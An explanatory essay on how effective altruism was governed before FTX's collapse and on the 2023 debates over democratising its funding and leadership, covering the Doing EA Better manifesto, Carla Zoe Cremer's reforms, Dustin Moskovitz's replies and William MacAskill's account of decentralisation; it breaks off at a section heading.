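# Proposals to decentralize effective altruist leadership after the collapse of FTX

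## How effective altruism was run before the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and then give and work accordingly. It took shape in Oxford between 2009 and 2011, around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its first donors mostly supported charities that fight extreme poverty, and many still do. Others focused on reducing the suffering of farmed animals, or on preventing catastrophes that could kill most people or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. The leadership disputes that broke out in late 2022 were about the movement, with its organisations, staff and money, and many of the critics still accepted the idea behind it.

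Effective altruists took up artificial intelligence because of their concern with catastrophes. Members compare problems by how much is at stake, how few people already work on them and how far extra effort would help, and by those standards many ranked the risk from advanced AI near the top. In the 2010s few governments or ordinary foundations paid for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. EA donors therefore supplied much of the field's money, and EA's careers advice, fellowships and student groups supplied many of its people. Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) records £3.8 million for the Against Malaria Foundation in the year to June 2022. It also lists £306,669 for a Berkeley organisation that supports research on existential risk, £185,665 for the AI safety company Conjecture and £161,831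 for AI Safety Support, which helps people into the field.

The movement is small and has no membership list, so Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* estimates its size from questionnaire response rates. About 40 per cent of people had answered in each group whose size was roughly known, such as active users of EA's online forum and regular attenders of local groups. Dividing the 926 respondents who called themselves considerably or highly engaged by that rate gives about 2,315 people. The response rate among the less engaged was a guess, between 10 and 30 per cent. The survey's estimate for all active members is about 6,500, with a 90 per cent interval of 4,700 to 10,000. The same method gives about 500 people working for EA organisations.

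Those numbers had certainly grown by 2022. Attendance at the main conferences rose 170 per cent in a single year. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports about 10,000 people actively involved in 2025 and 58,000 exploring. Its figures cover users of one organisation's programmes, including people who clicked on a link in a newsletter, so comparing them with the earlier numbers does not give a growth rate.

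### The funders, the host charity and CEA

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder in late 2022 and still is. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, which the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, lists as its own. For example, Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2023), an entry from just after this period, records $11 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for Effective Ventures to spend on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the projects it housed. This part of CEA's core funding came from Open Philanthropy's programme for building up the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks, although CEA serves the whole movement, including members who care mainly about poverty or animals.

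The second-largest funder was new. Sam Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire through FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency, and said he meant to give his fortune away. The FTX Future Fund said it was part of the FTX Foundation, and that Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main funder. It opened on 28 February 2022 with Nick Beckstead as chief executive and a team that included MacAskill. In its launch text, carried by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund listed the safe development of AI first among its interests and said it could, in principle, spend up to $1 billion that year.

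Much of the work that funders supported was done through Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities, one British and one American. As a fiscal sponsor, EV provided a legal identity, accounts, payroll and a board to projects that had none of their own. By mid-2022 these projects included CEA, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, the grantmaker EA Funds, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that had left the University of Oxford in 2021. Each had its own director, staff and plans, but EV was the legal employer of all the staff, as a reply beneath the announcement by EV Ops, its administrative arm, confirmed in September 2022.

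The British and American charities together took in £112.3 million in donations and grants in the year to June 2022, up from £39.7 million the year before. The accounts give £140.1 million, but that includes £27.8 million of the American charity's existing funds, which were added to the British accounts for the first time. Individual donors and Open Philanthropy were the main sources of the money. Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes $23.2 million to EV for an event venue, which became Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that EV bought in April 2022. It also includes $2.5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a project within EV, to develop the field.

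No outside body chose the boards of the two charities. Effective Ventures Foundation said that new trustees of the British charity were appointed "by the vote of the existing Trustees". That year the British charity was also the sole member of the American one, the nearest thing a non-profit company has to an owner. Project directors answered to the boards. Donors, project staff and the movement's members had no vote. The British trustees included MacAskill, Beckstead and Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy, so people from the two largest funders sat on the board of a charity that those funders supported.

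CEA runs the main conferences, the online EA Forum and support for local groups. Even insiders found the structure confusing, because until 2022 the charity that hosted CEA was also called the Centre for Effective Altruism. *CEA Disambiguation* explained that "CEA" could mean either the team that ran the conferences or the legal body that housed it along with 80,000 Hours and other projects. The host changed its name to Effective Ventures (EV) in August 2022, and the change was mentioned in passing a month later in a post about its operations team. One reader replied that they had not known there was a sharp distinction between the two. Another asked, two months before FTX collapsed, whether EV's trustees served fixed terms, given the board's "outsize role" in governing the community.

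### The collapse of November 2022

In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them because much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A New York court later convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. When the Future Fund opened, CryptoGlobe (2022) had reported that he hoped to donate "over a billion dollars" within a few years, and more after that. The fund had made around $100 million in grants by the time it closed, according to *Future Fund*, an entry in the movement's own reference pages on the EA Forum.

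The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November. Fortune (2022) quoted their open letter, in which they apologised that the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants". People and organisations that had planned on that money suddenly lost it, and those who had already received some worried that the bankruptcy proceedings would reclaim it. EV's British charity set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money it held and eventually returned about $4.2 million. Several of its projects cut their spending plans and looked for other donors. In practice, the obvious large donor left was Open Philanthropy, so the movement's money was more concentrated after the collapse than before it.

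Bankman-Fried was much closer to EA's institutions than donors usually are to the charities they fund. He brought them money and prominence, and his association with them helped his reputation. MacAskill had met him as a student and encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away, and Bankman-Fried later worked briefly at CEA. In the spring of 2022, MacAskill put him in touch with Elon Musk about a joint purchase of Twitter, with talk of billions of dollars. 80,000 Hours had interviewed him on its podcast and emphasized his frugality. The host later said that he had believed what he had read and was sorry if listeners came away with a false impression.

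Members soon began asking on the EA Forum what the leaders had known, who had decided to tie the movement to Sam Bankman-Fried, and who could have objected. Many had accepted that a small circle held most of the influence because they assumed the people in it were unusually good at judging others and spotting risks. The fraud alone does not refute that assumption, since professional investors missed it too, despite having more reason to study FTX's books and better access to them. A stronger objection to the arrangement was that the same few people advised on giving away Bankman-Fried's fortune, sat on the board of a charity that received part of it, and spoke publicly for the movement, while members who doubted their judgement had nobody to appeal to.

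### Formal and actual control

Formal control is the right, under law or an organisation's rules, to do things such as appoint a trustee, dismiss a director, sign a contract or own a name. Actual control is the ability to bring about or stop a decision, which can come from money, reputation or personal ties. A founder who owns a company mostly has both, but in EA they were spread across different people. EV's boards had formal authority over CEA and 80,000 Hours, but the project directors wrote the plans and the funders decided how large the plans could be. Open Philanthropy could influence EV's projects without the right to appoint anyone there, since a project that loses its main source of income shrinks or closes, whatever its board prefers.

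Bankman-Fried is the clearest example of influence that ran through relationships the formal rules barely covered. He held no office at EV, and the FTX Foundation's £1.5 million accounted for less than 3 per cent of the British charity's own donations and grants that year. But two of the charity's trustees worked with his philanthropy, one as chief executive of the foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission for England and Wales concluded in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that it was unclear at any given time whether the two were acting for the charity or for the foundation. The regulator found no evidence that either had acted against the charity's interests or that conflicts over FTX money had gone unmanaged, but it criticised the charity for not requiring new trustees to disclose such ties until October 2022.

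There was hardly any formal control over the movement as a whole. Nobody owns the name "effective altruism", and anyone may start a group that uses it. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) noted that neither EV nor CEA regarded itself as in charge, and quoted CEA's statement that it did not see itself as "having or wanting control over the EA community". But he also listed 17 people who would count as senior figures, including himself, and said that all of them held or had held a position at Open Philanthropy or a senior position at EV. They were in fairly regular contact, and around 30 senior people usually met once a year at a private forum. Open Philanthropy by then supplied around 70 per cent of the money for building the movement. The list dates from mid-2023, after the collapse, but most of the people on it had been prominent well before then.

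No one ran EA, but a few dozen people decided most of what its larger organisations did. In much of the argument after 2022, one side said that no one ran EA, and the other took this as a denial that those few dozen people had so much control. Anyone can look up a charity's trustees, but actual control has to be inferred from who paid, who was consulted and who knew whom. The most important evidence is often missing. For example, if a likely founder never proposed a project because they expected the one large funder to refuse, no grants list would include it. Critics could easily read too much into a friendship, and people inside the circle could easily overlook influence that they never had to exert.

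A charity can replace its whole board and still depend on the same donor. A new billionaire can change what the movement does without changing any rules, as Bankman-Fried did in 2022. Giving members a vote at CEA would have changed who held formal power over conferences and the Forum, but it might not have changed Open Philanthropy's grants.

Until November 2022, most decisions were made by a small group of people with many ties to one another: two funders, EV's trustees and the heads of EV's projects. Within weeks of FTX's collapse, people were openly disputing who should decide instead. Who decides now, especially about AI safety, is a separate question, because donors and organisations kept changing whether or not anyone carried out the proposed reforms.

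## The January 2023 proposals for democratic control

The most sweeping proposal was *Doing EA Better*, a manifesto of more than 20,000 words that about ten members of the movement posted anonymously on the EA Forum in January 2023. It covered how the movement reasons, whose expertise it trusts and who holds power in it. The group had started comparing complaints the previous summer and had written most of the text before FTX failed. The collapse gave them an audience and, in their view, a much stronger case.

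They argued that EA was decentralised in theory but centralised in practice. A small number of people controlled most of what an ambitious member might need, and members could not remove any of them. They wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded the creation or growth of almost every EA organisation, and that many smaller grantmakers depended partly on its money. A few people decided who could attend EA Global, the main conference. MacAskill, Ord and, until recently, Bankman-Fried made nearly all the media appearances. A handful of people, MacAskill above all, sat on the boards of a large share of the main institutions. Many of the leaders were or had been close friends, flatmates or romantic partners.

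The authors gave specific examples of ties between grantmakers and grantees. In 2015 Luke Muehlhauser left his job as director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, to join Open Philanthropy. Less than two years later Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000, and its grants to the institute eventually passed $14 million. The authors said they were not accusing Muehlhauser of anything, and the example doesn't show that any grant was bad. They also pointed to the Long-Term Future Fund, the part of EA Funds that supports AI safety work. Its conflict-of-interest statements from August 2019 showed that several grants had gone to grantmakers' housemates and friends. Outsiders could know this only because the fund had published the statements, and the authors complained that it seemed to have stopped doing so.

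The writers' main example was MacAskill's attempt to bring Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk together over Twitter. Bankman-Fried had promised his wealth to EA causes, so billions spent on Twitter would not go to other projects, and as far as the writers could tell, two men had settled the matter between them. They asked what an assembly of members would have decided. But the money was Bankman-Fried's, so even if an assembly had told MacAskill not to help, Bankman-Fried could still have bought his share of Twitter.

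The authors stayed anonymous because they expected to lose jobs, invitations and grants if they signed. Most of them lived on short-term grant-funded work or on savings. They believed prominent funders who said they welcomed criticism, but they also thought that grantmakers talked to one another and that a reputation for heresy would spread. One critic asked who, apart from one well-known case, had suffered for criticising EA. The authors replied that frightened people do not publish, so there would be few examples. That may be true, but it means that a lack of cases could never count against them, and it doesn't show how common the fear was.

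The manifesto ended with a long list of reforms, many with deadlines. Its authors put an asterisk beside the ideas they were less sure of, such as awarding a share of grants by lottery. The following demands had no asterisk.

| Demand | Deadline | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Give every user of the EA Forum an equal vote | 3 months | CEA, which runs the Forum |
| Hold assemblies on reform that any member can attend | 6 months | Any willing organiser |
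| Create democratic ways to change institutions' constitutions | 12 months | The boards |
| Decide institutions' strategy, funding and hiring policy democratically | 3 years | The boards and directors |
| Split Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and other large funders into smaller independent bodies | 3 years | Moskovitz and Tuna, and EV's boards |
| Halve each institution's reliance on EA funders and tech billionaires | 5 years | Each institution, and donors outside EA |
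| Decide grants collectively | 5 years | The donors |
| Let members elect leaders and recall them | None | The boards, once someone had defined a member |

The demand to change voting on the EA Forum was the easiest to meet. Votes there add to or subtract from a score called karma, and users with a lot of karma cast heavier votes, in some cases 16 times as heavy as a newcomer's. A comment at minus 5 after 15 votes may therefore have been upvoted by 13 of the 15 voters. CEA could have changed this in its software without asking any donor. Splitting up Open Philanthropy required a married couple to give up control of their own foundation. A more far-reaching proposal was for donors to commit much of their wealth to trusts that EA bodies would control. People within an organisation would decide how to run it, and members would decide only questions for the whole movement, through assemblies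 or polls.

John Halstead, who had written on climate change for an EA readership, replied that people were using FTX to argue for things unrelated to it. He agreed that EA organisations should move closer to standard charity governance, but thought this had little to do with democracy. The authors answered that they had never said their case originated with FTX. Both points seem right. An ordinary board with independent trustees and a register of interests addresses the problem of a charity being too close to its donor, and it gives members no vote.

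### Cremer's list and her funding experiment

Much of the programme came from Carla Zoe Cremer, then a doctoral student in psychology at Oxford. The anonymous authors italicised the reforms they had borrowed from her and took the item on collective grantmaking almost word for word.

Her argument began in an academic dispute over the study of human extinction and global catastrophe, which EA donors had done much to finance. She wrote *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) with Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper argued that the field's most influential texts combined three uncommon beliefs: that there is value in humans becoming something beyond human, that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being, and that effects on the far future can outweigh everything else. Under the resulting definition of existential risk,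 a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major new technology would be a catastrophe in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. In one survey the paper cited, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists hold the second belief.

Cremer and Kemp added that an unpopular view may be correct, but they objected to relying on it alone. If a small group with one outlook decides which dangers matter and what may be done about them, its mistakes harm people who never shared that outlook. They therefore called for a wider range of methods and for public deliberation about policy.

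The paper was about humanity's say over risks to humanity, so it offers little direct support for the 2023 demands that EA members have a say over EA's money. The demands' anonymous authors themselves described the typical member as a white man in his twenties or thirties from a well-off family in North America or Western Europe. A vote among members would spread power within EA without making its decisions much more representative of the world.

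The paper's reception became part of the case for reform. In the post announcing it, also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish and what funders would do. She later reported in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that some people had urged them to hold the paper back for fear that EA donations would stop. But in comments on the EA Forum, where she posts as CarlaZoeC, she wrote that about 30 people had commented on drafts and that EA members had "so far been kind" to her after publication.

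Some funders said on the Forum that they wanted to pay for criticism of EA, and Cremer sent them a list of proposed changes, *EA Structural Reforms*. List A, the ideas she was "pretty sure about", included protection for whistleblowers, full reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking, a public list of each institution's funders, more openness about the leaders' closed meeting, and collective decisions on funding within five years. List B held ideas she thought worth studying first, including taking decisions on strategy, funding and hiring away from directors and chief executives. *Doing EA Better* turned that idea into a demand with a three-year deadline.

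Under her plan for grants, funders would start by picking a "safe" cause area, presumably one where a bad grant does little harm. They would set aside several small pots of money and use a different method of collective choice for each. Specialists in the subject would always take part, with influence that suited their knowledge.

Every method would have two phases. In the deliberation phase, participants would collect arguments for and against the proposals and weigh them in public. In the voting phase, they would decide by simple majority or by a scheme such as quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they feel. Each person gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes for one proposal uses n² credits, so each extra vote for it takes more credits than the last. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes for a single proposal or five votes for each of four proposals.

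Cremer also wanted randomly chosen members to evaluate the decisions of an existing committee, a form of sortition (the selection of decision-makers or advisers by lot). The usual grantmakers would keep their jobs but would have to satisfy people they had not picked. Later, the size of the group would vary with the subject. Some decisions would go to specialists and a random sample of members, and others to any member or even the public.

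The list omitted how to judge which pot had done best, including who would score the grants and after how long. It also omitted whether the random sample could overturn a decision or only comment on it. All EA funding was to be collective within five years, regardless of the results from the small pots. Cremer acknowledged the lack of detail, writing at the top that she would spell out her reasons only if somebody signalled that it was worth her time.

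Cremer says that in February 2022, nine months before FTX went bankrupt, she spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for the measures. She then emailed him and his team some first steps for gathering data and offered to advise if they hired someone else to lead the work. MacAskill replied that he was busy and would pass it on, and she says she heard nothing more.

By the time of the Vox article, Cremer put more emphasis on experiments. She wanted EA's local groups to try online deliberation, its think tanks to run citizens' assemblies, and Open Philanthropy to fund a new organisation that would collect and publish the results. She also wrote that whistleblowing incentives and democratic grantmaking would probably have reduced EA's exposure to Bankman-Fried. She was more cautious on the Forum, where she posted as CarlaZoeC. She agreed that FTX had not proved her measures right, said they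 could lower a risk without removing it, and denied wanting every procedure to be fully democratic.

The whistleblowing half of the claim is more plausible. Some people had doubts about Bankman-Fried, and if they had had a safe way to voice them, members who were building careers on his grants might have heard them. Collective grantmaking has a weaker connection to the fraud. Cremer thought that a wider group would have included people who were more cautious about accepting the money. That may be right, but voting on how to spend a fortune doesn't let people inspect the company it comes from, and the voters have their own reasons to want the fortune to be real.

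### Whether larger groups choose better

Cremer and the anonymous authors both wanted democracy mainly because they thought it would produce better decisions. Cremer said in Vox that "hundreds of successful experiments" supported inclusive decision-making, and on the Forum she referred sceptics to the political theorist Hélène Landemore and to the work of Lu Hong and Scott Page. The theory is substantial, but whether it applies to grants depends on its conditions.

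The oldest result is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If 11 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right, and with 101 people it will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

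Similarly, when a group estimates a number, the squared error of its average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. If a project's true value is 10 and three people guess 4, 8 and 15, their average is 9. Its squared error is 1, while the individual squared errors average nearly 22, because the low guesses mostly offset the high one. If the three people guess 14, 15 and 16 instead, the squared error of their average is 25, and averaging barely helps because all three guesses are too high.

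*Doing EA Better* argued that EA's members read the same few authors, studied the same subjects and deferred to the same people. If this was right, grant panels drawn from those members would tend to make errors similar to those of the grantmakers they were supposed to correct. This criticism better supports bringing in outsiders, which the manifesto also called for, than polling members.

Hong and Page proved in 2004 that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same place, while in a varied group someone can usually improve on the solution where the others stopped. In the model, though, all the solvers agree on what counts as a better solution and can recognise one when they reach it. This is roughly true of engineers testing a bridge design,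 but not of people choosing between a grant for AI policy and one for technical research, who may disagree about what a good result would be and may wait ten years to see any.

Experiments with real groups partly support this idea. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues studied 699 people working in small groups and reported that groups did better across a range of tasks when members were good at reading one another's emotions and took turns more evenly in conversation. Members' individual intelligence mattered less. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran similar studies in 2017 but found that individual intelligence explained most of the difference between groups. Neither team studied tasks much like allocating millions of dollars.

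The manifesto also cited citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of the public hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. In the best-known case, the 99 randomly chosen members of Ireland's assembly took up the country's abortion ban in 2016 and recommended a far more liberal law than most politicians had expected. In 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. So ordinary people can work through a hard question and reach a conclusion that the wider public will accept. But the Irish assembly had months to consider one large moral question. A grantmaker faces a stream of small applications, often with private information about the applicant, and no referendum follows to show whether the public supports the choice.

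Specialists don't set a very high standard, either. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications to America's National Institutes of Health and found practically no agreement among reviewers about the same application. If experts differ that much, a funder loses less than it might think by trying another kind of panel. The research therefore gives good reason to try Cremer's small pots, but it comes nowhere near showing that all EA grants should be decided collectively within five years.

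Sortition may carry over best to a few broad questions, such as how to divide money between AI safety and global health. These questions depend on values as well as technical knowledge, they come up rarely enough to justify months of discussion, and the panel would not need to see anyone's confidential references. The anonymous authors had this use in mind when they mentioned major strategic decisions and "big-picture funding-allocation questions".

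### Whose money, and whose vote

The best-known reply appeared within days. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* argued that Moskovitz and Tuna could ask EA members for advice without being obliged to hand over their fortune. Its author asked what the reformers would do if the couple refused. EA organisations could form a cartel and turn down Open Philanthropy's grants, but that would put perhaps hundreds of livelihoods at risk, and it might drive away their existing donor and deter new ones. The author was more open to democracy at EA Funds, because it was a project within EV and took in other people's donations.

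A commenter on *The EA community does not own its donors' money* rejected its premise, arguing that many people had taken EA jobs for less than they could have earned elsewhere, and others had tried and failed to make fortunes for the cause, while the donors had got lucky. The commenter guessed that a fairer accounting would divide the claim on the money roughly 70/30 between donors and workers. This argument has some force as a reason for donors to listen, but it is harder to use as a rule, because the same reasoning would give Facebook's early employees, most of whom are outside the EA community, a claim on Moskovitz's money too.

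Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, argued that because EA's leaders say they are managing risks on behalf of everyone alive and future generations, outsiders may ask who chose them and why their way of deciding deserves trust. Her claim did not depend on who owns the money. It supports a duty to explain, but a reply in the thread under *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, apparently by Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, pointed out that it does not support a vote for EA members in particular. The reply said that the usual principles behind democracy favour giving a say to far more people than a self-selected movement. Another reader wrote that an EA member has no better right to decide about bed nets in Kenya than the Kenyans who would sleep under them.

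Moskovitz joined the thread and was less hostile to the idea than his defenders. He had read Cremer's proposal and seriously considered it, partly because, as he wrote, "I don't like having the responsibility". The question of who would vote stopped him. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had since started an organisation that favours government by lot. Rosenstein thought that there was no good way to define the electorate except by where people live or by including the whole world. Moskovitz also remembered a near-takeover of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, in San Francisco in 2015. And he did not see how to define who belonged to EA without first settling what its members must believe, including whether they must care about the far future or about shrimp.

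The anonymous authors answered him with possible tests: keeping a pledge to donate for some years, working at an EA organisation, running a local group, or participating actively in conferences. They added that sortition would discourage infiltrators, since few people would spend years pretending to be effective altruists for a tiny chance of a seat on one panel. This argument works better against a lone impostor than against a large group. If 1,000 people from another cause had met the tests and joined the roughly 2,315 engaged members that Rethink Priorities estimated for 2019, they could have expected 30 per cent of the seats on any random panel.

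Other readers suggested weighting votes by Forum karma, which takes newcomers time to earn. One of them calculated that if each point of karma controlled $10 of grants, a bright student who could earn 40 to 60 points an hour by insincerely writing what Forum users like to read would direct $400 to $600 for each hour spent. Delays and minimum periods of activity would make this harder, but they would also narrow the electorate towards the established users whose influence the reformers wanted to reduce. Moskovitz observed that continuing to add such rules would eventually recreate institutions.

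But EA was already sorting its members informally. Vox described a draft system, circulated at CEA in 2019, for scoring people who attended its conferences. It awarded points for intelligence only above an IQ of 120, and gave low values to people who worked on poverty or climate change and the highest to those who worked on AI or at EA organisations. Its originator told Cremer that CEA had dropped the idea. Still, anyone who admits people to a conference or gives them a grant has some notion of who belongs, and people could at least challenge a public test of membership. When MacAskill and others debated later in 2023 whether CEA should become a society with members, they returned to the problem of deciding who belongs.

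*The EA community does not own its donors' money* presented it as obvious that Berger and Holden Karnofsky, the other head of Open Philanthropy, chose grants better than almost any other member would, let alone a panel drawn by lot. Moskovitz worried that voters would drift towards popular causes, citing the climate fund that Giving What We Can listed among its top-rated ones. The fund's manager replied that it looked for neglected ways to influence the huge sums already going into climate policy. Another reader noted that it was one of 12 top-rated funds. The example suggests that Moskovitz and some of the movement's own evaluators disagreed about climate, but it doesn't show that the evaluators were wrong.

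Cremer's plan guaranteed specialists a weighted place, so the choice was not between Karnofsky and a random student. Moskovitz replied that, with specialists included, the plan began to look like what Open Philanthropy already did. He said its programme officers knew their subjects and consulted outside experts, and Forum users regularly criticised their decisions harshly. But Forum users cannot make a grantmaker respond. An accountability panel would have mattered only if Open Philanthropy had agreed beforehand to answer it or to change course when it objected.

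One commenter argued more modestly that democratic funding could help even if democratic institutions had worse flaws than the present ones, which were already serious. Two systems with different blind spots could do better than one because each would fund good work that the other missed. The movement's uniformity also weakens this argument, because voters would need to make different mistakes from Open Philanthropy, though they would not need to be wiser.

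Moskovitz also asked the anonymous authors why they needed his blessing. If they planned to start small, he said, they could raise a fund from other donors and manage it themselves, and Open Philanthropy might add money if the grants looked good. The challenge was fair but harder for them to meet than for him to make, since they had written that they barely had time to finish the manifesto. Another commenter warned that even a small trial would start quarrels about whether to count right-wing members, employees of AI companies, or Bankman-Fried in prison. Members did vote on some grants in later years, but the sums were far smaller than Open Philanthropy's.

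### The argument in 2025

*How Democratic Is Effective Altruism — Really?*, a 2025 post by a former insider, restated the case for democratic control. Its author still thought many of EA's ideas worth defending, but complained that the movement increasingly relied on large donors and resisted dissent, and that popular users of its Forum gained voting power they could use to bury criticism. The post reviewed Cremer's story and her list of reforms. It also discussed a 2022 contest, usually cited as evidence of the movement's openness, that awarded $120,000 to 31 of 341 critical essays, and asked which kinds of criticism had won.

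On LessWrong, a discussion site whose readership overlaps with EA's, one reader asked what problem democracy was supposed to solve. The reader argued that most people give little thought to how much good their donations do, so a movement that followed the majority's wishes would have to give up its own purpose. The reader also noted that an organisation can depend less on its present donors only by finding others, and asked for a specific plan. The first objection applies to a vote of the whole public, which few reformers had proposed for EA's budget. The second is harder to answer, because neither Cremer's list nor the 2023 manifesto had named the new donors who would replace half of the money from EA's funders within five years.

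Another reader thought that democratic reform could work if only people inside each charity could vote, because they know the work and are harder to manipulate. This avoids the question of who counts as a member, since a payroll is easy to check. It is also close to the staff self-management that *Doing EA Better* had recommended. But it would give staff a say only in how their employer spends its budget, while the donor would still decide how large that budget is.

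## Will MacAskill's case for decentralisation and Michael Plant's reply

In June 2023, five months after the anonymous manifesto, MacAskill published *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, an account of who decides what in the movement. It contains very little about FTX because a law firm still investigating EV's ties to the exchange had asked him not to write about the past, which some readers thought a poor excuse. He wanted influence to spread more widely, but his account, unlike the manifesto, did not propose giving anyone a vote. Michael Plant, a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, a research group on well-being, replied in two long comments. Plant thought MacAskill had understated how concentrated power was, and asked why he had not considered making CEA democratic.

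### Five kinds of centralisation

MacAskill thought people were arguing past each other because they treated centralisation as one scale. He separated five dimensions and placed EA on each.

| Dimension | What it asks | MacAskill's placing of EA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making power | How far a small group determines what everyone does | In the middle |
| Ownership | Whether anyone legally owns the name or the ideas | Very decentralised |
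| Group membership | How hard it is to get in or out | Fairly decentralised |
| Information flow | Whether news travels only down from the decision-makers, or also up and sideways | Fairly decentralised |
| Culture | Whether people feel free to think and act for themselves | In the middle |

MacAskill then divided decision-making power again, into authority, where people do what someone wants because that person could punish a refusal; deference, where they trust that person's judgement; and persuasion, where they have heard good reasons. He had rarely seen anyone in EA give orders that others followed without broadly accepting the reasons. He thought deference was more common, since many people choose a problem to work on because better-informed people rate it highly. He wanted less deference, but accepted that nobody has time to check everything.

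MacAskill added a discussion of culture late in drafting and came to think it mattered more than he had thought. For example, a single organisation runs the Burning Man festival in Nevada but encourages the people there to behave almost like anarchists. EA's members prize independent thought, but many are very scrupulous and worry that stepping out of line makes them bad effective altruists. Harsh criticism online adds to the pressure to conform.

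MacAskill ranked organisations by how centralised they are overall, from North Korea at the top down to American start-ups, and put EA next to the looser religions and many social movements. A reader objected that loose membership cannot make up for tight control of money, so the most centralised dimension should count for most. The reader would have put EA higher, between the Scouts and sports associations. MacAskill replied that he had not meant to average the five dimensions and agreed that decision-making power was the most important.

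MacAskill's main complaint was that EA had "the worst of both worlds". Many people, inside and outside, took it for a single body with a plan, so one organisation's mistake damaged the rest. But no one had the authority to make the whole movement act like a single body. Members who noticed a gap assumed that someone central had considered it and had a reason for leaving it, when often nobody had tried to fill it. One reader thought this mix might equally be the best of both worlds, because EA organisations share what they learn while anyone can start a project without permission. Even so, people who wrongly believe that someone is in charge will still wait for them to act.

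MacAskill also used the example of a child drowning in a pond to try to explain why the same quarrel kept recurring. A lifeguard has signed up to save the child, while a passer-by who wades in has only tried to help. But if the passer-by is in the way of better swimmers, onlookers may fairly hold them to the lifeguard's standard. MacAskill suspected that EA's central organisations saw themselves as passers-by, while critics saw them as lifeguards, or as passers-by blocking better swimmers. The distinction is useful, but it favours the organisations less than he may have hoped, because CEA runs the only large EA conferences and a rival would have to persuade the same funder to pay for a second set.

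### The arguments on each side

MacAskill gave the most weight to two arguments for a stronger centre. The first was that someone who harasses members or cheats donors can hurt the whole movement, and small organisations that do not share information may each see too little to act. He also thought that a centralised movement could decentralise more easily than the reverse, so staying centralised kept both options open. A reader doubted this, arguing that projects struggle to drop the EA label or go against the consensus around them, while joining EV or following Open Philanthropy's preferences is easy.

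MacAskill also gave several lesser arguments against decentralising. Separate organisations duplicate work such as setting up a payroll or taking legal advice, which a joint one does once. Charities can't use prices to learn which services people need most. Wealth and fame are so unevenly spread that one donor and one public figure will probably dominate, whatever anyone intends. And some decisions affect everybody, such as whether to associate with a very public new donor. MacAskill did not name Bankman-Fried there, but the reference was clear.

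On the other hand, he feared that the founders' views would become fixed. He had been struck by how long climate economists kept using models he considered inadequate, and one explanation he had heard was that William Nordhaus, the first major figure in the field, had started with them. The danger would be greater in EA if people who disagreed with the early thinkers left, because those who stayed would then see little disagreement.

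He also valued competition. Emma Abele and James Aung thought CEA was serving some student groups badly, so they set up the Global Challenges Project to serve them better. Probably Good started as a rival to 80,000 Hours, and 80,000 Hours encouraged it. Open Philanthropy funded both newcomers. To its credit, the main funder therefore tolerated competition among the organisations it paid, but a founder it turned down would have had a much harder time.

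MacAskill's main argument against further centralisation was that it probably would not work. A central body could bar people from conferences or refuse them grants, but those people could carry on and still call their work effective altruism. A membership system would be extremely hard to introduce. He could not think of anyone with the ability, wish and standing to lead the attempt who did not have something more important to do.

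Readers disputed this. One said they had come up with 17 steps towards centralisation in five minutes, most of them quite practical, that CEA, EV or Open Philanthropy could take. Another began listing such steps, including drawing most money from one source, holding invitation-only meetings of leaders and passing important information along privately, then noticed that EA was already doing most of them. MacAskill largely agreed with the second reader. His point about feasibility is a reason not to bother centralising further, but it doesn't show that EA is already too centralised. To support that claim, he needed his arguments about fixed ideas and competition, in which he had less confidence. He said he would be interested to see a new head of CEA, or someone at Open Philanthropy, experiment with more central control in some areas.

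### His proposals and the example of philosophy

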